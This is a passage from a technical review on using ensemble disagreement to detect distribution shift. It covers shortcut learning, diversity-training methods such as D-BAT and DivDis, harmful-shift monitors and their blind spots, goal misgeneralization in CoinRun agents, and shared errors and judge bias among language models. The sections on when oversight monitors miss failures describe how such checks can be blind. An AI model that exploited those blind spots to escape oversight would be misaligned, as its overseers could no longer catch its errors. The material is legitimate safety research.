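The red 8 meets all three conditions. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) measured accuracy in a similar case in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They trained models to tell the first five digits from the last five, adding a binary "background colour" that tended to match the label in training and reversing the match at test time. Accuracy on the reversed data fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation between colour and label in training, although shape alone could separate the training classes.

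They used a maximum-margin classifier, which draws its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Only one boundary does this for a given set of features and examples, so retraining on the same data would produce an identical classifier. The two would never disagree, whatever their accuracy.

The closest evidence on unseen colours comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022). *Agree to Disagree* trained pairs of networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, then tested them on blends of the two, including blends that went well beyond either digit. The ordinary pairs were uncertain only near the boundary between the digits. Far from that boundary, the entropy of their averaged prediction was low. Mutual information cannot exceed that entropy, so the two networks must have nearly agreed about images unlike any in training. By analogy, a colour halfway between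 red and green might split an ensemble, but every member would probably classify an unfamiliar shade on the far side of red as red.

A change in the labels alone can't affect disagreement between models, as the earlier spam filter example showed. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested label-free indicators on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes to the data. The combined indicators caught every change that affected the inputs but missed the one that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Disagreement between models would have missed that change too.

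### Ensembles trained with a colour or a single pixel

Only the first case, the missing colour, has been measured directly. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks on this task, using 10,000 images of the digits 1 to 9 and the three groups above. They coloured either the whole image or a single pixel in the top left corner according to the image's group. The colour cue appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They repeated every experiment three times.

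They then showed the ensembles uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from training. No answer is correct for a zero, so a good ensemble should be uncertain. To see how much the networks depended on the colour cue, they also measured accuracy on familiar digits without it, where guessing would score about 33%.

| Cue in training | Share of images with the cue | Accuracy on familiar digits without the cue | Disagreement on the most uncertain zeros |
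|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | Varied, rarely complete |
| Colour | 50% | 95% | Somewhat raised |
| Colour | 95% | 67% | Almost complete |
| Colour | 100% | 41% | Almost complete |
| One pixel | 50% | 87% | As varied as with no cue |
| One pixel | 95% | 67% | Raised, but less than with colour |
| One pixel | 100% | 68% | Raised at first, then falling |

With a strong colour cue, the three networks were each close to certain but chose different groups, so mutual information was near its maximum and the members' own entropy was near zero. The ensemble without a shortcut gave a much weaker signal that the zeros were unfamiliar, even though its networks classified uncoloured digits with 97% accuracy and the networks with the colour cue were nearly useless on them.

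Wimmer and colleagues attribute the conflict to the shortcuts. Only one mapping from images to labels is true, so when networks contradict each other with full confidence, at most one can have learned it and the others must rely on something false. They also point out that shortcuts produce no conflict if all the networks learn the same mapping, and that ambiguous data can cause conflict too.

The plots behind these results show only the least confident 20% of predictions. Three networks that picked a group at random for each image would give three different answers on 22% of images, enough to fill such a plot. The paper states that the colour-trained networks conflicted on most of the zeros, but the plots don't show how often.

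Two variations weakened the effect. With five networks, the conflict stayed strong for the colour cue but was milder for the pixel. Five networks can't all choose different groups when there are only three, so larger ensembles will contain some agreement by chance. The networks also disagreed less on familiar digits without the cue than on zeros, although disagreement was still high among the most uncertain predictions when all the training images had been coloured.

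The exception is the last row of the table, where every training image carried the coloured pixel. There, the networks disagreed about the zeros early in training but began to agree again in later epochs. Wimmer and colleagues call this "a sort of model collapse" but did not test what caused it.

### Why a shortcut can raise disagreement or remove it

Training determines a network's answers only for the kinds of input in its training data. Every network that learns from the coloured digits has to treat red as a sign of 1 to 3, so they all give the same answer on a red 8. If all the training digits were coloured, no example shows what to do with a white one. Each network's answer then depends on its starting weights and the order of its examples, which differ between networks.

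*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the epistemic uncertainty within a deep ensemble arises only from randomness in training. A rule that every random seed produces therefore adds nothing to the measured uncertainty, even if the rule is false. Disagreement is evidence that the training data did not determine an answer, but it can't be used to judge whether the answers that training did determine are right.

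This explains the colour results but not the renewed agreement with the one-pixel cue, since the pixel was missing from the zeros too. The difference may come from how computers represent colour. A white digit contains equal amounts of red, green and blue, so it may present all three cues at once, and small differences between networks could decide which cue each one follows. A black corner pixel presents none of them, so the networks would fall back on shape or some default answer.

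The accuracy figures fit this idea loosely. Without the cue, the pixel-trained networks scored 56% on familiar digits after 15 epochs and 68% after 20, while the colour-trained networks stayed at about 41%. If the pixel-trained networks had learned some of the shapes, they might have started to group zeros together by shape. But the standard error on the 68% is 11 points, and nobody has tested the explanation.

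The number of available shortcuts also matters. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) compared digits with one misleading colour to digits with several coloured patches. With several patches, individual networks relied on different sets of patches, and averaging them improved accuracy on new data. Averaging did not help when there was only one colour. The paper measured accuracy rather than disagreement, but networks that rely on different patches can disagree when the patches conflict, while networks that all rely on one colour will agree.

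### Measurements where the cue contradicts the true feature

Literature searches found no direct measurement of how often ordinarily trained networks disagree when a learned cue contradicts the true feature. The searches covered three standard tests: coloured digits with the colours reversed, the Waterbirds dataset, and agents trained on the game CoinRun. In Waterbirds, models must tell land birds from water birds, and most training photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water. Existing studies report accuracy, confidence or a single model's uncertainty, which allow some indirect conclusions about disagreement.

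When there are two labels, the share of examples on which two models disagree is at most the sum of their accuracies. Low accuracy therefore limits disagreement, as it did for the BERT copies on passive sentences.

Pagliardini and colleagues provide two cases where this ceiling is low. They joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a coat or a dress. Either half predicted the label in training, but in the test images they chose the digit at random, so it matched the clothing only half the time. Ordinary networks were right on 52.9% of the test images. If they got all the matching images right, they were right on only 5.8% of those where the digit and clothing conflicted, and pairs of networks disagreed on at most 12% of these conflicting images. With photographs of cars and trucks in place of clothing, accuracy was 50.0%, so under the same assumption pairs disagreed on almost none of the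 images. The paper has no disagreement figures for ordinary ensembles on these tests because Pagliardini and colleagues expected the networks to learn nothing that generalises.

*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) reports that an ensemble's accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% on data like its training set to 85.0% on the shifted test set. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 3.1 to 14.9 points. If the ensemble was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on the shifted images was about 99.9%. The average couldn't be that high if the members often disagreed, so they probably agreed on most of their mistakes. This is an inference from the calibration error, and the ensemble could have been underconfident on some images.

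Uncertainty can still be higher on conflicting images if the training data contain a few of them. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, proved this for a linear classifier with one true feature and one shortcut, both equally noisy. In a fraction δ of the training data, the shortcut points to the wrong label. If σ² is the variance of the noise and the true feature has weight 1, the best linear classifier gives the shortcut a weight of

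(1 − 2δ) × σ² / [σ² + 4δ × (1 − δ)].

With δ = 10% and σ² = 1, the weight is 0.59. When both features point to the same label, they push the classifier's score an average of 1.59 away from the decision boundary. When they conflict, they partly cancel and the average is 0.41, so the classifier is usually less certain. In a classifier that ignored the true feature, nothing would cancel, so its scores for conflicting inputs would be exactly as far from the boundary as its other scores, and it would be just as confident.

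Experiments with a pretrained image network fit this result. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues let the network choose which coloured digits a human should label, from a pool in which 10% had the reversed colour. The goal was at least 60% accuracy for every combination of colour and label. When the network chose the individual images with the highest uncertainty, it needed about 350 labels to reach the goal, and random choice never reached it. Uncertainty therefore carried some information about the reversed images. Averaging it over groups of images from the same source reduced the number of labels needed to about 67. The uncertainty came from dropout in one network, so the result does not show how often separately trained networks would disagree.

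*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a stronger signal in Waterbirds. Its method slightly perturbs a single trained network and flags the training images that the network classifies least stably. It flagged about 70% of the images in which bird and background conflict, but only 7.3% of land birds on land and 3.5% of water birds on water. The network had already fitted the labels of these images, so the instability may reflect exceptions it had memorised. It might classify new conflicting images by their background without any instability.

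The same problem appears in agents trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through a level from left to right to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained this way ran past a coin in a new position and continued to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found the same behaviour in a separate replication. Agents that share this habit would probably choose the same moves near a misplaced coin, but neither result includes a measure of disagreement. Both papers found that varying the coin's position more during training reduced the problem. In the replication, varying it within the last 20% of the level was enough.

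*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured the uncertainty of one such agent and let it ask an expert for help whenever its probabilities for the next move were too spread out. The agent rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin. It asked most often after reaching the far wall, where the coin had always been in training but was now missing. The contrast is the same as between a red 8 and a white 5. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain, because the expert could step in before the agent had passed the coin.

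### Which assumption fails in each method

In a simpler version of the coloured digits, there are two labels. Shape always gives the right label, while colour gives it for 95% of familiar images and 60% of new ones. Suppose every network follows colour. The error then rises from 5% on familiar images to 40% on new ones, but the disagreement that the methods from earlier sections measure stays at zero.

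Mutual information assumes that the ensemble represents all the plausible rules. Here it omits shape, so the score is zero for every image.

Disagreement equals error when the votes are calibrated, meaning that an answer with a given share of the votes is right that share of the time. Here every model follows colour, so the answer that colour predicts gets 100% of the votes, but it is right only 60% of the time. The models never disagree, so the estimated error is 0%, while the true error is 40%. The calibration error from the earlier proof (the CACE) is |0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0| = 0.8.

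Agreement-on-the-line assumes that agreement follows the same line as accuracy. If the networks differ only slightly, their agreement barely drops on the new images, so the fitted line runs close to the diagonal and gives an accuracy estimate of about 95%. Confidence-based estimators such as ATC assume that networks are less confident when they are wrong. Colour is as clear in the new images as in the old ones, so the networks stay confident and these estimators also give a figure near 95%.

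Germain and colleagues' bound can still hold, but only if the analyst knows how much more common images with a misleading colour have become, and the analyst doesn't have that information. These images rise from 5% to 40% of the data, a factor of 8, so the bound is 8 × 5% = 40%, exactly the true error. An analyst who guessed a factor of 2 would get 10%. Chuang and colleagues' method also depends on an unknown quantity. If their check models all follow colour, the proxy risk is zero, and the whole error falls in the term for the best check model's error, which the analyst doesn't know.

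El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimity rule is safe if the class of models contains the true rule and the classifier considers every rule that fits. If a colour rule and a shape rule both fit the training data perfectly, the classifier abstains on a red 8 because they disagree. A handful of trained networks does not meet the second condition, because the shape rule may fit perfectly but not be among them. Rejectron also needs a search that can find the shape rule, and Cohen and colleagues' imitator needs the true model to be among those it keeps.

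If the critic can use only colour, Rosenfeld and Garg's bound fails as it did in the earlier example with backgrounds. Disagreement with the true labels rises by 35 points, while disagreement with the critic does not rise. Whether this happens depends on what the frozen features contain. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives a favourable example. A Waterbirds network trained without any conflicting images scored only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background. But networks pretrained on ImageNet learned the features of the birds almost as well as networks trained without the background shortcut. A critic using such features could learn to classify by the bird and expose the failure.

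Trinh and colleagues trained a helper on the shifted CoinRun levels to decide when an expert should take over from the agent. Given the screen, the helper called the expert on 11.4% of steps with a coin present and never when the coin was absent. Given only the agent's internal features, it called the expert on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one. The researchers conclude that the features probably don't represent the coin. If so, no critic built on those features could detect that the agent is running past the coin.

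The monitors for harmful shift depend on the same distinction. D3M samples new final layers on top of fixed features, and CALD retrains only a model's last layers, so both can miss the failure if the earlier layers have discarded shape. Detectron trains whole critics on the original inputs, so it could in principle learn shape. But that requires training to find the shape rule even though the reward for disagreement is small and colour is easier to learn.

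When the labels themselves change, a critic fails whatever features it uses. Pagliardini and colleagues state the assumption behind this kind of search, that some function is optimal on both the training data and the new data. If a green 5 belonged to one group in training and belongs to another now, no function of the image can give both answers, so a critic that fits the training data has to repeat the outdated one.

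## Training models to disagree on unfamiliar inputs

If every ordinary training run finds the same shortcut, a developer can use diversity training, which rewards models for differing from one another as well as for fitting the labels. Critics are also trained to disagree, but only to bound error or test for a shift. In diversity training, the developer wants to keep the second model because it may have learned the true rule instead of the shortcut.

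Some older ensemble methods trained models to make different predictions on the training data. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* found that this forces a tradeoff between diversity and accuracy, because two models that disagree on a labelled example can't both be right. The methods below let models agree on the training data but train them to differ in their predictions on new inputs or in the features they use.

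### Rewarding opposite answers

Pagliardini and colleagues call their method D-BAT, for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. It needs labelled training data and some unlabelled OOD data, and it works as follows:

1. Train a first network in the usual way.
2. Train a second network to fit the labelled examples, with a penalty for agreeing with the first network on the unlabelled OOD inputs.
3. To add more networks, repeat step 2 and penalise agreement with all the earlier ones.

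For two labels, A and B, the penalty on one input is

−log[p₁(A) × p₂(B) + p₁(B) × p₂(A)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The sum in brackets is the chance that a label drawn from the first network's probabilities differs from one drawn from the second's. If both networks give A a probability of 99%, that chance is 2% and the penalty is 3.9. If the second network switches to 99% for B, the penalty falls to 0.02. A weight α sets how much the penalty counts against fitting the training labels. With more than two labels, the method takes the label that one network predicts and treats all the others as a single alternative.

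Pagliardini and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that training a second network to disagree with the first on unlabelled images makes it learn a feature the first ignored. Suppose colour and shape both match the label in every training image but conflict in every unlabelled image, and the first network follows colour. To disagree with the first network on the unlabelled images, the second has to give the label that shape indicates. Following shape also fits the training labels, so the second network follows shape on both sets of images.

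Training both networks at once was unstable and tended to lose the simplest solution, which may be the right one.

The table shows accuracy on test data. In the first three rows, the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training and was random in the test data. For the last column, the unlabelled data came from a different source than the test data, such as images of object classes absent from the training and test images, or data from another hospital.

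| Training data | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each with its own colour | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue samples (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

(The last column for coloured digits comes from an easier task with five digits, on which ordinary training scored 27.1%.)

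The gains were very large where the shortcut was perfect, but they can depend heavily on the unlabelled data. In the third row, pictures of frogs and cats did little to help the second network tell cars from trucks. Gains were also small on two datasets with weaker shortcuts, with accuracy rising from 86.0% to 88.7% on Waterbirds and from 50.4% to 51.1% on OfficeHome.

All these figures are for the better network of each pair, which Pagliardini and colleagues chose by its accuracy on labelled validation images. In the first three rows, the shortcut was random in those images too. D-BAT trains without labels from the new distribution, but the reported results relied on some to choose the better network.

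### Independent answers and a few labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make that choice an explicit part of the method, which they call DivDis. It uses one network with shared feature layers and several heads, which are separate final layers that each predict a label. The loss has three parts:

1. Cross-entropy for each head on the labelled data.
2. The mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the unlabelled data.
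3. An optional penalty on heads whose predicted labels have implausible frequencies, which stops a head from giving every new input the same label.

This mutual information is calculated across many inputs and measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's. It is a different quantity from the mutual information that measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two labels and each head predicts each label half of the time. The mutual information is 1 bit if the heads always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one head's answer reveals the other's. It is zero if they agree on half of the inputs, because their answers are then independent.

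Lee and colleagues trained the heads to make statistically independent predictions rather than opposite ones, because a head that reverses another head's answers still relies on the same feature.

To choose a head, they rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, have a person label those with the largest differences (16 by default), and keep the head that gets the most of these right. In a two-label task, exactly one of two heads is right on each input where the two disagree, so each label favours one head over the other. If the better head is right on 80% of these inputs, 15 labels are enough to identify it with a probability above 99%. If the heads disagree on only 10% of inputs, someone labelling inputs at random would need about 150 labels to get 15 on which the heads disagree.

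For the hardest test, Lee and colleagues removed all photographs with conflicting bird and background from the Waterbirds training set, but the unlabelled data still contained such photographs. The figures below show the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background, and each method used two heads or networks.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
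| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues (below) | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two ordinary networks gained about one point, presumably because neither had learned to use the bird. With four labels, DivDis also beat two methods that used 128 labelled photographs from the new distribution for training. On the images that join a digit to a car or truck, DivDis scored above 75%, while existing methods did no better than chance, and one label was enough to identify the better head.

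DivDis is less impressive when the training data already contain some conflicting examples. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, whether or not its settings were tuned using labels for the shortcut. An earlier method, which retrains a network with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong, reached 81.1% when tuned with those labels but 40.6% without them.

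### Different features without new data

D-BAT and DivDis both need unlabelled data from outside the training distribution. Teney and colleagues, whose 160 ordinary networks all used only the digit in their four-part images, instead penalise models for relying on the same features of the training examples, which requires no such data.

The method measures a model's reliance on each feature by the input gradient, which is how much a small change in that feature would change the score of the predicted label. For every training example and every pair of models, it multiplies the two gradients feature by feature, adds up the products and includes the sum in the loss. If the two features are digit and clothing, gradients of (2, 0) and (1, 0) give a penalty of 2 because both models respond to the digit. Gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 3) give a penalty of zero because the models respond to different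 features.

The models still fit the same training labels, so their answers match at the training points. Their gradients differ there, so their answers diverge as inputs move away from those points.

Teney and colleagues tested the models on versions of the four-part images where only one part was informative. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each part. The last row is for networks trained on images where only that part was informative, which shows the accuracy this type of network can achieve.

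| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained on that part alone | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Each model typically did well on one part, and even in large collections more models relied on the simpler parts than on the photograph. The gains were much smaller on more natural images. One dataset shows people doing six activities in settings that differ between training and test, such as climbing on rock and then on ice. The accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1% on that dataset, and from 82.9% to 84.2% on PACS, averaged over its four styles.

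These accuracies are for the model that scored best on the test data, so they show what a perfect choice of model would achieve. Teney and colleagues argue that choosing a model requires some information from outside the training data. If people's appearance and the background predict the activity equally well, nothing in the training data shows whether the task is to recognise activities or places. A small labelled OOD set could supply this information, or an expert could inspect which part of the image each model uses.

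### How much disagreement to ask for

Pagliardini and colleagues criticised the loss in DivDis with a toy example. Points lie on a square, and the label depends on whether a point is on the left or right. The training points fill only the top left and bottom right corners, so height predicts the label equally well, and the first model uses height. The unlabelled points fill the other two corners, where height always gives the wrong label. D-BAT finds the correct vertical boundary, while minimising mutual information, as DivDis does, gives a diagonal boundary that is right on only half of the unlabelled points.

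Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that whether DivDis or D-BAT does better depends on the unlabelled data. If the points cover the whole square evenly, height predicts the label correctly for half of them, and DivDis finds the correct boundary while D-BAT overshoots it.

Both results follow from how much disagreement each loss rewards. In a two-label task, the true rule disagrees with a shortcut exactly where the shortcut is wrong. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the second model disagrees with the first on every unlabelled input, so it suits data where the shortcut is always wrong. DivDis rewards disagreement on about half of the unlabelled inputs, which suits data where the shortcut is right only by chance.

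If the shortcut is right on 80% of the new inputs, the true rule disagrees with it on 20%. A second model that disagrees with the shortcut on half of the inputs must be wrong on at least 30%, and one that disagrees on every input is wrong on 80%. Having to fit the training labels may limit how often the second model disagrees, but it does not steer the model towards the right amount.

Benoit and colleagues confirmed the pattern on the images that join a digit to a car or truck. Each method was most accurate at the ratio the theory predicts and lost up to 30 points of accuracy at other ratios. Changing the weight α or adding models did not make up for the loss. As the shortcut approached 100% accuracy on the unlabelled data, both methods fell to chance, because the data no longer contained any inputs on which the two rules give different answers.

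They suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the shortcut's accuracy on the unlabelled data. But without labels, a developer doesn't know this accuracy. The estimators in earlier sections are meant to estimate the same quantity, and they fail when all the models rely on the shortcut.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same case, in which the shortcut works perfectly in training, so the data can't determine the correct rule. The method learns a set of concepts and uses selective disagreement. In principle, selective disagreement suits a shortcut that still works on most new inputs, because the true rule then contradicts it on only a few.

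### Models that differ in useless ways

A second network can satisfy the loss without learning anything about the task. Suppose the training digits were scanned on white paper and the unlabelled digits on grey. The second network could predict from the digit's colour on white paper and reverse that prediction on grey. It would fit every training label and disagree with the first network on every new image without using shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of D-BAT, which fails when distinguishing the unlabelled data from the training data is easier than learning a different feature.

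This risk partly explains why the best value of α ranged from one millionth to 1 in their experiments. Large networks learn such tricks more easily, so they need a weaker penalty. The penalty must also be weak when the first network already does well on the new data, because disagreeing with its correct predictions produces errors.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty with two classifiers on images that join two digits. When they kept accuracy high, the classifiers barely improved at using the harder digit. They attribute this to the many ways two networks can have perpendicular gradients while encoding the same information. They also acknowledge that the method might need more than two classifiers.

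Benoit and colleagues proved that diversity on its own guarantees little. Take four new images whose correct label is A. Seven models could label them as follows:

AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBAA, BABA, BAAB, BBBB.

Any two of these models disagree on at least half of the images, which meets the proof's condition for diversity, but none labels more than two images correctly. The same construction works for larger sets of images, with almost twice as many models as images. A flexible network can produce any of these labellings while fitting the training data, so diversity training succeeds only if something else leads the second model to learn sensible rules.

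That steering comes from the network's architecture and pre-training. Benoit and colleagues tried a range of pretrained models on OfficeHome and on Waterbirds without conflicting photographs. The second-best model scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, no model was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do best. Adding heads or networks did not close the gap. With the second-best model on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% whether it trained two networks or five. Teney and colleagues did find that larger collections helped, but their images contained four separate cues to discover.

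The best architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and built two unlabelled sets, each designed so that the shortcut one architecture tends to learn was always wrong. On the first set, D-BAT scored 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. On the second, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%. Each architecture worked only when the unlabelled data contradicted its own shortcut. In all of their comparisons, Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone picks the best of the trained models, so a developer with few labels to choose by might get worse results.

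### Diversity at ImageNet scale

Most of these experiments use small images or a handful of classes. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, adapted D-BAT's penalty to ImageNet, where it is unclear what the unlabelled OOD data should be. Their method, SED, makes three changes:

1. It applies the penalty to hard training images instead of OOD images. An image counts more if the ensemble's loss on it is high, and all images count less early in training, when the ensemble is still unreliable.
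2. It compares one random pair of networks per batch instead of all pairs.
3. It trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

The next table gives accuracy for the averaged predictions of five networks. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R contains renditions such as drawings. For D-BAT and DivDis, Rubinstein and colleagues used ImageNet-R as the unlabelled data.

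| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary ensemble with varied training settings | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| DivDis | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| D-BAT | 37.8% | 45.2% |

SED reached 43.0% on ImageNet-A with five networks and 50.6% with fifty. The two earlier methods did worse than an ordinary ensemble, and DivDis did worse than a single network even on images like those it was trained on. The starting network was already strong, and training its copies to disagree apparently lost more correct answers than it gained.

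*DIVERSE* produces different models with less computation and no retraining. It adds small adjustable layers to a trained network and searches for settings that preserve its accuracy but change its predictions. The search found such variants for handwritten digits, chest X-rays and CIFAR-10.

### Whether the regained disagreement works as an alarm

Lee et al., Teney et al., and Benoit et al. used diversity among models to find a better one. In their main experiments, they did not test whether the disagreement produced by training signals a shift. Pagliardini et al. tested this in two experiments on single inputs.

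The first experiment was the test on blends of 0 and 1 from the previous section, with the other eight digits as D-BAT's unlabelled data. Far beyond either digit, the D-BAT pairs were uncertain where ordinary pairs had been confident, though the amount of uncertainty varied widely between runs. In the second experiment, ensembles of four networks were trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as D-BAT's unlabelled data, and then tested on images from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles assigned many of these images to a class with a probability above 90%, while most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 70%. D-BAT's accuracy on the familiar classes was only slightly lower, at 91.2% against 92% for ordinary ensembles. The result is encouraging because the unlabelled images came from a different dataset than the unfamiliar test images, and a monitor has to be trained before anyone knows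 what the shift will look like.

In a larger test, Rubinstein and colleagues scored each image by adding up, over all labels, the highest probability that any network gave each label, which is a smooth version of counting the different labels predicted. They report that this score beats many existing OOD detectors. The label count was also a strong signal for the five SED networks that best detected new object classes. These networks predicted an average of 1.36 different labels for a familiar image and 4.11 for an image from OpenImages, compared with 1.05 and 1.23 for an ordinary ensemble. But the networks that best detected corrupted images predicted five different labels for practically every image, familiar or not. At most one of the five can be right, so their average accuracy on familiar images was at most about 20%. For this ensemble, only the smooth score separated familiar images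 (3.98) from mildly corrupted ones (4.16). To choose between the two ensembles, a developer would also have to know which kind of shift to expect.

None of these tests involves a shortcut that becomes misleading, which is the case where disagreement in ordinary ensembles stays low. In the earlier two-label example, colour gives the right label for 95% of familiar images and 60% of new ones, and shape is always right. If diversity training yields one network that follows colour and one that follows shape, their disagreement rises from 5% to 40%, which a monitor would detect.

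The same rise could be a false alarm. If the deployed network follows shape and the extra network follows colour, disagreement again goes from 5% to 40%, although the deployed network is right on every image. Labelling a few of the images the networks disagree on would show whether the deployed network is wrong. If a monitor trains its networks to disagree on the new batch itself, part of the disagreement would come from the training, so the monitor would also need a baseline from familiar batches, as in the test by Ginsberg and colleagues.

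## Agreement among language models and reward models

A developer who trains several classifiers on one hospital's scans can compare how often they disagree on a new batch with how often they disagree on familiar scans. Most questions put to a language model have no such reference point, because the model learned from text on almost every subject and no clear line separates questions that resemble its training text from questions that don't. (Language models fine-tuned for a single task are an exception, and agreement-on-the-line often works for them.) People therefore use agreement as a direct check on correctness, putting the same question to several models and trusting the answer if they all give it.

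When two language models give different answers to a question with only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence that both are right, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and the models may have picked up the same misconceptions. How strongly a match suggests a correct answer depends on how often models that are wrong give the same wrong answer.

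### How often wrong answers match

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement between models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so excluding correct answers separates shared mistakes from shared knowledge.

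| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matches expected by chance | Matches observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

The chance levels differ because HELM questions have three wrong options and most Hugging Face questions have nine. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than expected by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

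Shared errors matter most on hard questions. Suppose two models are both right on 30% of a set of four-option questions and both wrong on 40%. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, 69% of their matching answers would be correct. If their wrong answers matched at HELM's average rate, 56% would be correct. On an easier set, with both right on 70% and both wrong on 10%, the same change lowers the share only from 95% to 92%.

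Models matched more often when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies match about 60% of the time when both are wrong. For two models one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%. The effect of accuracy was smaller on Hugging Face, at about five points. The accuracy effect also appeared when 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

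Part of this trend could come from the questions rather than the models. Questions that two strong models both miss tend to be harder and odder than those that two weak models both miss, and they probably have wrong answer keys more often. A wrong answer key can make good models appear to share an error, as a mislabelled image can.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their score, CAPA, corrects for chance with the same formula as error consistency, the score used earlier for image classifiers, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. Observed agreement here is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws one from its own probabilities. Chance agreement, for questions with K options, is

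a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (K − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85%, CAPA is 0.57.

### One model as the judge of another

Using one language model to grade another is common, but errors the two models share distort the scores. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the judge's answers as the answer key, so a model's score was its rate of agreement with the judge.

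Suppose models are scored by how often they agree with a judge model. The judge is right on 80% of questions, a weaker model is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the weaker model scores 64%, four points too high. At the same match rate, a stronger model that is right on 90% of questions, and wrong together with the judge on 8%, scores about 83%, seven points too low, because it loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. The judges on HELM made both kinds of error, and they often especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

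Goel and colleagues had nine judge models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was right on 41% and Llama-3.1-70B on 51%. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not remove the bias if the two models still make similar mistakes.

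### When a favourite letter looks like shared ignorance

Some agreement between language models comes from the format of the test. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined the common view that disagreement between models reveals missing knowledge. If it does, each model should get questions that need the same piece of knowledge all right or all wrong. Ali looked for such clusters of questions in the answers of 24 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Mistral, Llama, Phi and Gemma, to 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

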